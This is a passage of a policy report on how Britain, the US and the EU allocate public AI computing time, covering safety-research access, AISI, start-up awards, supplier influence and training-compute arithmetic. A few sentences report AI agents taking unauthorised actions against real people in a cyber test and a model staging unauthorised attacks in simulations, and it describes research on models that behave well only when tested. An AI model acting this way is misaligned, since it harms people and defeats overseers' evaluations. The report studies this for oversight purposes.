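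President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the pilot continued. By March 2026 it had supported more than 670 research projects and made 67 classroom awards, according to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that NSF launched an operations centre in September to widen access to computing and other resources for AI research.

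### How many awards went to safety

The pilot's rules require it to post the title and abstract of every project it supports, so outsiders can classify the awards themselves. The number of projects that count as AI safety research depends heavily on the counting rule. Under a wording rule, a project counts if its title or description includes terms such as "secure", "robust" or "trustworthy", while under a purpose rule it counts only if its main aim is to find, explain or reduce harmful or unreliable behaviour in AI models.

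The two rules give very different results for the projects that official accounts described in 2024. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes three. Wenqian Dong's team planned "reliable and secure" AI models to speed up large simulations. Ravi Madduri's team planned "trustworthy, robust" models that several institutions could train without sharing private data. Lijing Wang's team planned to model how water moves on mountain slopes. Two of the three projects pass the wording rule, but none clearly passes the purpose rule.

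Bates described another four research projects, not counting three that mainly served teaching. One of the four, at the University of Utah, tested whether language models remain reliable and trustworthy after researchers compress them to save computing power. It meets both rules. The others concerned energy storage, science videos for deaf students, and proteins.

| Rule | Safety projects among the seven described in 2024 |
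|---|---|
| Wording | 3 |
| Purpose | 1 |

Officials choose such examples for publicity, so these seven are weak evidence about the other awards. If two reasonable rules can produce counts that differ by a factor of three, a year-by-year count could rise or fall just because applicants changed their vocabulary. The purpose rule is better for judging access for safety research, but many cases are borderline, so two people should apply it to each abstract independently.

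Machine records would not settle whether computing time is used for safety or capability work. Gan notes that computing time is easy to measure and that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. The purpose of the work is much harder to see.

Any count of safety projects should give their number as well as their share. Suppose 15 of the 35 first-round projects had been about safety, and 5% of the 670 by March 2026. The share would have fallen from 43% to 5%, while the number more than doubled, from 15 to about 34. Critics of the broader call would cite the fall in share, and its defenders would cite the rise in number.

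### AISI's guaranteed time

British ministers promised computing time to one institution, AISI, instead of naming safety as a theme. DSIT's compute roadmap guaranteed it a dedicated track on AIRR with "sustained capacity", which AISI itself allocates. AISI was to use the track to evaluate leading models, look for ways to make them misbehave and analyse the risks of the most advanced AI.

DSIT did not give the size of the track in hours or as a percentage. The trade body techUK welcomed the roadmap but wrote that "more detail is needed" on the new allocation system, including AISI's part in it. The UK AI Security Institute describes having "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the country's exascale programme, but that figure covers the whole of both programmes and does not show AISI's share of their time. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) does not identify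 the machines behind AISI's tests of more than 30 advanced models. Without such figures, nobody outside government can judge whether AISI has too little time or leaves some of it unused.

There is a good case for giving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) its own computing capacity, because some of its work is unsuitable for an ordinary shared machine. In 2026 AISI staff found that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests. The roadmap's promise of computing in "trusted environments" therefore matters as much as the number of hours, since a general competition might award the hours without providing the isolation.

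AISI mostly helps outside researchers in a different way, through its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI behave as people intend. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI, and the project can add credits for cloud computing and for the use of companies' models. Staff decide on each package case by case, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The first round drew more than 800 applications, and 60 projects won support.

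The UK government announced up to £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon for the project. At an assumed price of £3 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy about 1.7 million hours, or 28,000 for each of the 60 winners if divided equally. Each share would be nearly three times an AIRR entry award and enough for one of Tice and colleagues' training runs. The arrangement makes safety researchers depend partly on the industry they study. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had raised for alignment research by February 2026.

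Outsiders can also get access to Isambard-AI through AISI, at least occasionally. O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom work at Geodesic Research, a small research group in Cambridge, thank AISI for access. In *Alignment Pretraining*, people from the same group instead thank the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, so they seem to have gained access by two routes. Both teams included a researcher from AISI. Personal contact may therefore help, which is normal in science but would disadvantage a capable group that knows nobody at the institute.

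AISI could publish an application form and set aside a fixed number of computing hours for outsiders, but it would then need staff to judge the proposals. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn against stretching AISI's technical staff too far and do not want AISI to become a research funder. UKRI already has a system for reviewing applications, so it could run a small call for safety research proposals with AISI's advice.

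### A proposal for 200,000 GPU-hours

A hypothetical team from a British and an American university wants to find out how open-weight models recognise when they are being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only during tests could mislead its developers. The team plans several thousand short experiments on models of different sizes and needs 200,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, equivalent to about 23 chips running for a year.

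Frontier has eight GPUs per node, so the same number of GPU-hours would be 25,000 node-hours there. Its chips are older and slower, so the work might need up to five times as many, or 125,000 node-hours.

| Route | Size of a normal award | Whose support the team needs most |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Fellow applicants |
| AISI's track | Unpublished | AISI staff |
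| INCITE | Mostly 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | Expert panels and computing centres |
| ALCC | About 680,000 node-hours on average | A Department of Energy programme manager |
| NAIRR pilot | No set upper limit | The pilot's reviewers |

The project is a good size for AIRR's open access call. It requests 2.5% of the call's budget, comfortably within the limits for a single project. Its subject is harder to fit, because the team must present it as "AI for scientific discovery". The team can do this, since the area includes new algorithms and the project is developing new methods for studying complex systems. But the reviewers are fellow applicants, perhaps a materials scientist and a cancer researcher, and they might reasonably ask what discovery the project will lead to.

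The team could improve its chances by studying a protein model instead of a general language model. That would fit the theme better and might produce good biology, but it would leave the original question unanswered because a protein model can't recognize a test. A themed call can distort safety research in this way even when it funds the researchers, and the distortion would not be visible from the list of winners alone.

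The team also has to wait, because the 2026 call closed in July. Meanwhile, it could apply for an entry award of 10,000 GPU-hours, 5% of what it needs, to test its methods. Assessors for that award look for a link to government policy, and the team could cite the government's own institute for this subject.

AISI's own track would suit the subject best, because AISI works on models that hide their abilities during tests and could offer advice as well as GPU-hours. The team's chances depend on whether AISI wants to collaborate and has time to spare. If AISI offered cloud credits instead, 200,000 GPU-hours would cost about £600,000 at the price assumed earlier, which is more than many Alignment Project grants.

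INCITE has no list of favoured subjects, so the team would not have to disguise its work. But the proposal is too small. INCITE suggests that projects needing less than about 165,000 node-hours look elsewhere, and this one falls short even at 125,000. When the U.S. Department of Energy announced the first NAIRR awards, it also invited AI researchers to apply to INCITE, but this team would have gained little from the invitation. A discretionary award from the director of the Oak Ridge centre could help the team get started.

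ALCC accepts smaller projects, but the team would need a sponsor at the Department of Energy. It might find one by arguing that laboratories cannot rely on AI for fusion or materials research if they do not know when it behaves differently during tests. This is a fair argument, but the need for a sponsor gives one official a lot of influence over whether the project goes ahead.

The NAIRR pilot is the team's best choice in the United States. The American university would have to lead, since the pilot is for US-based researchers. The project would have matched the first call's theme almost perfectly, although six months might have been too short. The later call still includes interpretability in its first focus area, and its awards last a year. According to the pilot's FAQ, applicants usually hear back by the end of the month after they apply, and requests have no defined upper limit. A large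 request may still fail for lack of capacity. David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on one of the pilot's machines for his work on proteins, though hours on different machines are hard to compare.

The same proposal therefore faces a different obstacle on almost every route: its subject at AIRR, its size at INCITE, the need for a sponsor at ALCC and limited capacity at NAIRR. A safety theme would remove only the obstacle at AIRR.

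### Whether a named priority protects safety research

Supporters of steering can fairly cite NAIRR's first call. Because a president had decided safe AI mattered, NSF wrote interpretability into the instructions and gave most other subjects lower priority, so a reviewer who preferred agricultural research could not easily mark down a safety proposal for its topic.

Relying on such a priority is risky because it can end quickly. About four months after the pilot began, NSF had broadened its call to AI research in general. Biden was still president, so a change of administration was not the cause. NSF may have wanted to serve more people, as a national research resource is supposed to do. A safety team that had hired staff in the hope of a second round on that theme would still have been disappointed.

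AISI's guarantee has lasted longer, but it rests on a policy paper, so ministers could change it without passing a law. It also protects the institute more than AI safety research as a whole. In 2025 AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and Beaumont described its new remit as more focused. Research on bias, which NSF had welcomed in its first call, may now have little chance of getting AISI's computing hours, however good it is.

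Some evidence suggests that safety researchers can get computing time without a named priority. *MoRFI* and *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, which both appeared in April 2026, before the open access call, acknowledge the use of Isambard-AI. But rejected projects leave no such acknowledgements, so these examples cannot show how many good safety proposals failed. UKRI could make this clearer by publishing success rates for proposals that mention interpretability, evaluation or alignment.

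The later NAIRR call may be the best model for AIRR because it gives safety a clear place among several aims without making every other researcher wait. If UKRI added "AI safety and interpretability" to its six priority areas, the imaginary team could describe its project honestly and still have to compete on merit. Other applicants would lose little unless many more safety teams applied, which would be good evidence of unmet demand. Unlike a reserved share, the change would not guarantee a minimum amount of safety research, so people who expect severe harm from AI within a few years may think it too weak.

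### When AISI lost early access to new models

In September 2026 AISI lost access to new models from leading AI companies, a problem that more computing time could not solve. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked the companies to withhold the models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill and, evidently, on that of the American government.

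The restriction applied to new models, and AISI continued to publish results on other models. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But tests before release are especially valuable because a company can still fix faults before the public gets the model. In 2025 AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse and found dozens of weaknesses. That work required the companies' cooperation, which Isambard-AI could not have supplied.

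Open-weight models are the nearest substitute, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can run them on its own machines without asking anyone. It found that two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If AISI could study only open models, it might learn about a new cyber threat several months after the first companies had built models that pose it. That delay would be far longer than the 17 days it lost, and the gap may be wider for other abilities.

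Models that an institute trained itself would be a worse substitute. Tice and colleagues could measure what their small models preferred to do, but those models lacked the skills to reason at length or use software tools, so the study could not have shown whether a leading model would sabotage a real task. Even with all of Isambard-AI's time, an institute would still be far from reproducing the latest model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and it would learn about the faults of its own model rather than those of the company's.

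Some kinds of research need both compute and model access. Even with a leading model's weights, a team could not study its internal workings without GPUs, and a team with API access might run out of credits before finding out what the model can do. The NAIRR pilot has tried to provide both by combining public machines with contributions from AI companies. Those contributions are voluntary, and each company can decide which models to include.

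Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need legislation to give AISI a right of access. Even a law might not fully protect that access, because an American company could face a conflicting request from the White House.

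## Who gains capability from steered compute

AISI was vulnerable in September because only a handful of companies, most of them American, can build the most capable AI models. Governments often present steered compute as a remedy for such dependence. It can help, but an award that strengthens a small AI company may also strengthen the much larger company that made the chips.

### Four kinds of concentration

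Capability can pile up in a few hands in four separate places, and each needs its own measure.

| Concentration among | What it looks like | A useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutions | A few universities and laboratories win most of the machine time | Share of GPU-hours that goes to the top ten |
| AI companies | A few firms build the models that everyone else uses | Leading firms' share of training compute |
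| Suppliers | Most machines use one maker's chips or a few companies' clouds | Share of public spending by supplier |
| Countries | Most AI compute sits in one or two countries | Each country's share of world capacity |

If the British government gives a London start-up a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, the start-up becomes a slightly stronger rival to the leading AI companies, and Britain relies a little less on foreign models. If the machine is full, university groups lose those hours. The suppliers' position hardly suffers, because Isambard-AI consists of Nvidia chips on a Hewlett Packard Enterprise platform, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, and every successful user gives the government another reason to buy similar chips next time.

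Cloud credits make the trade-off sharper. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 of commercial cloud computing per project from approved providers. At the £3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the maximum award would buy about 133,000 GPU-hours. The pilot can spread capability among small firms without taking computing time from universities, but all the credits are spent with cloud companies. Applications were open for only a week, which favoured firms that already had a plan.

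Public purchases can also weaken a dominant supplier. The US Department of Energy (DOE) bought AMD processors for Frontier and Intel ones for Aurora, and Dawn in Cambridge uses Intel processors too. These orders gave Nvidia's rivals revenue and a reason to improve their software. But scientists had to adapt programs written for Nvidia chips.

### How award size changes who benefits

The number of awards that UKRI's 2026 open access call could make from its budget of 8 million GPU-hours varies widely with award size. The last column is based on the training runs in Tice and colleagues' safety experiments, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours each.

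| GPU-hours per project | Projects | Chips running nonstop for six months | Training runs per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 228 | 50 |
| 200,000 | 40 | 46 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 2 | Half of one |

With a million hours, a team can train a fairly large model and have time to repeat the work if something goes wrong. The machine's staff can also get to know all eight teams. But a few mistakes in selection would waste much of the budget. If each project independently had a one-in-four chance of a useful result, the chance that all eight failed would be 0.75⁸, or 10%. With 40 projects at the same odds, it would be about one in 100,000. Smaller projects may have worse odds, particularly if they need more hours than they get.

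With 200,000 hours, a team can compare several versions of a medium-sized model or adapt a large one, but it probably can't train a large general model from scratch. An award of this size seems to suit much academic research, and 40 awards allow teams to try competing approaches to the same problem.

Entry awards of 10,000 hours reach by far the most people. They let newcomers test software, learn how the machine works and find out whether an idea deserves more time. But few of the 800 projects would finish anything substantial, and many would need help. INCITE's specialists support four or five projects each, so giving all 800 the same level of support would take at least 160 specialists.

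More awards can still leave compute concentrated in a few institutions. A large university can enter as many teams as it likes, and one that wins a quarter of the awards gets 2 million hours whether it holds two big projects or 200 small ones. However, eight awards can reach at most eight lead institutions, while AIRR has had users at 43 universities. A limit on each organisation's share of hours would reduce concentration more directly than smaller awards would.

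The selection criteria can favour the same institutions again. In the open access call, UKRI asked for "previous use of GPU compute", and the UK government had asked in June 2025 for previous use in frontier AI research. These requirements reduce the risk that a team will waste a large award, but they also mean that a group needs some compute before it can win more.

AIRR's smaller awards give newcomers a way to start. Besides the entry awards, Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists up to 20,000 GPU-hours for small and medium-sized organisations, also for up to three months. A funder could split 8 million GPU-hours into 100 awards of 10,000, 20 of 200,000 and three of a million. The best entry projects could then move up to larger awards if those calls opened often enough. A newcomer who finishes a three-month award and waits most of a year for the next call may lose the staff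 who learned to use the machine.

Companies also need money to use a large award. Under the support ratios in the open access call, a small firm doing a feasibility study with 50,000 hours, worth £150,000 at the assumed price, would need at least £64,000 of other eligible costs. With the maximum of 1.4 million hours, it would need £1.8 million for a feasibility study or £5.1 million for experimental development. UKRI sets stricter ratios for medium-sized firms, whose compute may make up at most 60% of costs in a feasibility study and 35% in experimental development. These rules limit subsidy, but they also restrict the biggest awards to firms that have already raised a lot of money.

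### What the Sovereign AI Unit gives and gets

Britain's Sovereign AI Unit goes further than UKRI by choosing individual companies to strengthen. It has £500 million and makes early investments of up to £10 million. It also offers up to a million GPU-hours of compute per start-up, which it describes as "fully funded".

The UK government named the first recipients in April 2026 in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The unit made its first equity investment in Callosum, which writes software that lets different kinds of chip work together. Six other companies received compute through an open call. Prima Mente studies brain disease, Twig Bio designs microbes, and Doubleword, Cosine, Cursive and Odyssey work on AI software and models.

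Cosine, which makes AI coding tools for defence and other regulated industries, received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, enough to cover 50 entry awards. Tarre (2026) reports that the company had previously raised $8 million from investors (*UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). At the assumed price, the award is worth £1.5 million, roughly a quarter of what Cosine had raised.

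The unit also secured an option to take part in Cosine's next funding round and a right of first refusal on future investment in several of the other recipients. Such a right normally lets its holder match an outside offer before the company accepts it. The UK government presented these options as a way to ensure that "the public captures value" from the compute, but did not give their size or price.

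A company worth £20 million might receive £1.5 million of compute and grow to be worth £40 million. If the state had taken new shares in exchange for the compute, it would have owned about 7% of the company, and its shares would now be worth £2.8 million. If it only has the right to invest at the new market price, it pays £1.5 million for shares worth £1.5 million, and the existing owners keep all of the earlier gain. Unless that right comes with a discount, it earns the public nothing for the compute. It is still useful, because the state can skip companies that fail and may get into a round that other investors want to join.

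### Building rivals or picking winners

Supporters of the unit think Britain relies too heavily on a few foreign technology companies. Young firms often cannot raise enough money to train a serious model until they have shown that they can train one, and free compute lets them do so before they have raised the money. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* argues for "concentrating every pound" on fields where Britain has strengths and government backing could help build a global winner. With £500 million, Britain cannot support every field at a useful scale, so it has to choose among them.

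Cosine illustrates this argument at its strongest. The company says it works with British defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, some of whom legally cannot send their code to foreign-managed servers. Its software runs on a customer's own machines without an internet connection. A British supplier could therefore add competition in a market where a leading American chatbot may not be an option.

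The objection is that officials have no special talent for finding successful companies. Britain tried this in 1968, when the government helped create International Computers Limited (ICL) as a national rival to IBM. It supported ICL for years with money and public contracts, but ICL never caught up, and the Japanese company Fujitsu took control in 1990. One failure does not prove that a new fund will fail, but it shows how easily a government can keep supporting a national champion after the reason for doing so has gone.

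Free compute may also go to firms that would have managed without it. Cosine says its coding models had beaten those of OpenAI and Anthropic on independent tests for two years, which casts doubt on the idea that a shortage of compute was holding it back. It says it lacked a model trained on British infrastructure. Such a model may matter to defence customers, but it increases national control and does not obviously increase capability. Cursive's founders are former senior staff of Google DeepMind and would probably have found investors anyway, though perhaps in California.

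Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared firms that narrowly won DOE small-business grants with those that narrowly missed them. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Later grants of up to $1 million had no such effect. The early grants helped cash-short firms most, and seem to have worked by paying for prototypes. Start-ups use free compute in a similar way. On this evidence, Sovereign AI might achieve more by giving 100,000 compute hours to each of ten unproven firms than by giving a million to one that already has wealthy backers.

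Private co-investors may also improve the choice of companies. James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann (2015) studied venture-backed companies in 25 countries and found that those with both government and private investors raised more money than those with only one kind. They were also more likely to be sold successfully or go public. Good companies attract both kinds of investor, so government money does not explain all of the difference. Still, the finding supports Sovereign AI's policy of investing alongside private funds on market terms. Its compute awards lack this check, because a company can receive them without new money from a private investor.

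Sovereign AI can also invest in a start-up, give it compute and help it win visas, public contracts and "routes into new approaches to regulation". The unit offers up to £100 million in procurement contracts, under which suppliers keep their intellectual property. Each kind of support may be sensible alone, but if one company receives several, the state has a financial interest in a company whose unselected British rivals may be just as good. There are probably many such rivals, since the unit received 200-odd applications for compute. In June it doubled the compute for start-ups but did not announce the total in hours.

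Public support also does not guarantee that the capability stays British. An option to invest does not let the state stop a sale, though ministers can block some takeovers on national security grounds. In November the state joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a chip designer valued at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If Sovereign AI had put in its usual maximum of £10 million, it would own about 0.2% of the company. The other investors include CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company. Fractile could still reduce concentration among suppliers by giving buyers an alternative to Nvidia, even if foreign investors collect most of the profit.

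### What suppliers contribute to Genesis and NAIRR

American programmes depend on suppliers more openly. The White House (2025) order that began the Genesis Mission included computing from industry partners among the mission's resources. *U.S. Department of Energy Announces More Than $800 Million in Partner Commitments* (July 2026) lists these partners' promises of compute, credits, cloud services, access to AI models, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding.

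The $800 million total includes both cash and cloud credits, which can cost donors very different amounts. A dollar of cloud credit costs a company whatever it spends on running the machine, which may be much less than a dollar if the machine would otherwise have stood idle. DOE did not break the total down by company or separate the cash from the credits, so outsiders cannot tell how much the donors are giving up.

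Google Cloud (2026) promised $40 million of AI tokens and cloud credits for Genesis researchers. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google commits USD $40 million to US Genesis Mission* that the support covers one year of access for tens of thousands of users, including operations and management staff at the national laboratories. The support is valuable, but it also serves as a large free trial of Google's services.

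After a year, a laboratory's staff may have built their working habits and software around Google's tools. Suppose moving to a rival would cost $3 million, and the laboratory expects to need the service for another three years. Google could then charge up to $1 million a year more than the rival before the move became worthwhile. DOE can reduce this advantage if it agrees renewal prices in advance or pays for tools that work with several companies' models.

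The NAIRR pilot has relied on similar gifts since its launch, when Nvidia pledged $30 million of computing and software and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits. Small colleges gained resources they could not have bought. Researchers also learned to use the donors' products, which gained the suppliers future customers. A count of the researchers served would show only the benefit to the colleges.

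Suppliers can also influence a programme's standards. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the consortium two jobs that bear on competition: helping members work together on bids for funding, and running "member-driven" groups on subjects such as data standards and cloud infrastructure. By July the consortium had 41 members from industry, charities and philanthropy, besides the government's own laboratories and sites, and the department was only then expanding its work with universities. Chip and cloud companies know a lot about these subjects, but a data standard that suits their products could make it harder for others to compete.

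There are two protections. First, the members include direct competitors. The US Department of Energy (DOE) lists AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq as partners as well as Nvidia, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell cloud services. Second, DOE wants the mission's products to be "architecture-agnostic" (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025), which presumably means they should run on different makers' chips. Requiring each project to demonstrate its software on two kinds of chip would make this goal easier to enforce.

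### Who owns the results

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the order told the US Department of Energy (DOE) to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and clear policies on intellectual property. DOE's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains a set of these agreements, which cover organisations that win Genesis awards and their project partners. They do not govern the $800 million of donations, whose terms DOE has not set out in its announcements.

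The rules on data are fairly strict. Project partners may use only cloud services they have approved in advance, and these services must prevent the provider from keeping the data or training on it. Nobody may put protected data into a generative AI service unless the data's owner agrees and the service is set not to learn from it. If laboratories enforce these terms, a cloud company cannot use a project's unpublished fusion data to improve its own models.

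Ownership of a model depends on what the partners negotiate. Each partner owns what it develops alone, and partners share what they develop together. For a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model that a project has trained further on its own data, the template offers three choices:

- The partner that did the training owns the new weights.
- The partners own the weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the model's design and training code, while the other partner owns the weights for the particular task.

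The original model's licence still applies, so a laboratory could own its new weights and yet need the AI company's permission to distribute them.

Another clause determines who can use the model outside the project. Under one option, a company partner can deploy it across the United States, while DOE and the laboratory may not share its unpublished parts outside government, except with their contractors, for two years. That would give the company a two-year lead over competitors, built partly on public data. Under the other option, DOE and the laboratory's operator can deploy the model, and the company may not pass it on. Two projects with the same computing hours and the same science could therefore have opposite effects on concentration among companies. DOE could show this by publishing which option each project chose.

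The Genesis agreements favour American over foreign capability. Foreign organisations cannot receive awards unless DOE grants a waiver, and the work must normally take place in the United States. In the version for proprietary data, a winner must also wait two years after the project before sharing unpublished results with foreign-controlled organisations, unless DOE approves or the results are released free to everyone. INCITE, by contrast, accepts researchers from any country. Genesis may spread capability within the United States, where universities lead most of its awards, while widening the gap with other countries.

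The sample agreements cover research results, not later purchases, and the announcements of partner support do not specify what a laboratory will pay when its free credits run out. That price will probably affect suppliers' power more than any clause on ownership.

### Programmes meant to spread access

The European Union has tried to make access easier for small firms in general rather than choose champions. Its AI Factories are centres around EuroHPC's supercomputers that offer computing time, training and technical help. EuroHPC had selected 19 by late 2025. Small firms and start-ups can use them free for research and innovation, and choose a route mainly by how much computing time they need. Beginners get a small fixed amount, first come, first served. Firms with some experience can use a fast route for up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and larger requests go through a fuller review.

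A firm with a modest project can therefore get started without persuading an official that it is strategically important. But some firms that pass the size test are well funded. Under the EU's definition, a firm qualifies if it has fewer than 250 staff and either sales of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. An AI company with 200 employees, low sales and €500 million of venture capital would normally pass. EuroHPC could reserve some of the free hours for firms that have raised little money, which would help newcomers more than the size test does.

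In the United States, NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) is intended to reduce the concentration of capability in a few research institutions. NSF announced the $100 million programme in August. It expects to give about ten groups of universities, companies, charities and local governments $4 million to $12 million each over five years. Each group must explain how it will serve smaller institutions, including community colleges. No state or region can win more than one award.

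NSF will not pay for any computers, cloud time or software. Each group must raise that money itself and show that it has these resources or is acquiring them. NSF's share pays for specialists, training and coordination. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, a hub could afford between four and twelve of them. This is a sensible use of public money because many colleges lack the staff to use a large machine even when they get time on one.

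Regions differ greatly in how much they can raise for hardware. A group with a rich university and a technology billionaire nearby might raise $50 million, while a poorer one struggles to raise $5 million. NSF expects awards to grow with the population a hub serves and the scale of its resources, so regions that raise more private money may also receive more federal money. The programme could spread access within successful regions but widen the gaps between regions. Planning grants will help some weaker groups to prepare, but NSF would help them more if it paid part of the hardware bill where local donors are scarce. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026, so there are no results yet.

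| Programme | Who benefits directly | What they get | Who supplies the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI compute | Start-ups that officials select | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | AIRR, mainly Isambard-AI |
| AIRR rapid access | Small and medium-sized British organisations | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | AIRR |
| UK cloud pilot | Small and medium-sized British firms | Up to £400,000 of credits | Commercial cloud companies |
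| EU AI Factories | Small firms and start-ups, among others | Free time and technical help | EuroHPC's machines |
| NSF regional hubs | Colleges and researchers in each region | Staff and training worth $4 million to $12 million per hub | Whatever each group can fund |

### Public programmes beside private investment

These programmes are small next to what companies are spending. The British government's plan for AI hardware is worth £1.1 billion, while two companies, the chip maker AMD and the cloud provider Nebius, have together committed nearly £4 billion (Blackman 2026, *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*). A single funding round for Fractile was about as large as the entire Sovereign AI fund.

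The gap is wider in the United States. The White House counted more than $5 billion of federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025 that their Stargate project would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That plan averages $125 billion a year, about 25 times the whole federal commitment. Announced plans often slip, but spending at even a tenth of that rate would exceed the Genesis total in six months.

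The comparison is similar for computing time. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the size of the EU's planned gigafactories, can supply a million GPU-hours in ten hours. It could supply the entire budget of UKRI's open access call in a little over three days. However such a budget is divided, it will not let a start-up match OpenAI or Google on compute alone. A start-up may still compete if it uses less compute, has better data or serves customers that the leaders neglect, as Cosine hopes to do.

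Steering can make a much bigger difference among organisations that start with almost no compute. At a college with no GPUs, 10,000 GPU-hours can determine whether a researcher tries an idea at all, and half a million can replace months of fundraising for a company with $8 million. Governments can check whether they are reaching such users if they publish the GPU-hours each organisation received and how much compute it already had. Programmes usually report the number of projects supported, which is not enough to check this.

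Governments also have some influence over suppliers, mostly when they buy. In one of its procurement challenges, Sovereign AI invites companies to test new hardware and software that could make AIRR more efficient, and a successful trial might give a small chip designer its first important customer. Britain's planned £750 million machine is a much larger opportunity. Before it signs the contract, the government can insist on software that runs on several makers' chips and on fixed prices for later upgrades. The government will have far less bargaining power once thousands of researchers have written their programs for one supplier's machine.

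## Which models are trained on public machines

Researchers and companies have used public machines to train open language models, weather and medical models, and a few commercial products. The total number of GPU-hours a government has limits the size of the models they can train, however it divides the hours. Apertus, a Swiss language model and one of the largest of these models, took over three times as much computing as the biggest AIRR award could supply.

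### How much training an award buys

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. The chips in Isambard-AI can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. They spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so suppose that a training run achieves 40% of that speed. One GPU-hour then provides

10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

For an ordinary language model, a good rule of thumb is

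training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

The last column of the table shows the largest model that, by this rule, an award could train on 15 trillion tokens, the amount of text used for Apertus.

| Amount of time | GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest model on 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR entry award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 160 million weights |
| Cosine's award from Sovereign AI | 500,000 | 7 × 10²³ | 8 billion |
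| Largest award in the 2026 open access call | 1,400,000 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 22 billion |
| Whole budget of that call | 8,000,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 130 billion |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47,700,000 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 760 billion |

These figures are generous because they assume that every hour goes into one run and nothing fails. *Apertus* (2025) reports a training run on the same kind of chip. The main run took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime, which works out to 31% of peak speed. With overheads, the team estimated that the job would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which lowers the rate to 21%. At that rate, the largest AIRR award provides only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

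Some projects get much less computation from each GPU-hour. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Lucie, a French model with 7 billion weights, took 574,564 GPU-hours on the Jean Zay supercomputer and was trained on roughly 2.3 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that is about 10²³ FLOP in total, and less than a sixth as much per GPU-hour as Apertus's main run. A government that estimates a project's training compute from its GPU-hours alone can therefore be off by several times.

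In December 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Running at 40% of its peak speed for a full year, Isambard-AI would perform about two-thirds that many operations. A single public machine could therefore, on paper, supply as many operations as went into some of the year's leading commercial models.

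The statement does not show that Bristol could build its own Claude, because it covers most of Anthropic's models but not necessarily the strongest. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guessed that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and it keeps many of its methods secret. A team that did not know those methods would get a weaker model from the same number of operations.

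The final run is also a small part of a company's computing bill. At the £3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about £210 million. Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Much of that must go on serving customers, but some pays for experiments that show which large run is worth doing. A team with a single public award has to plan its run with far fewer experiments.

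### Language models for Europe

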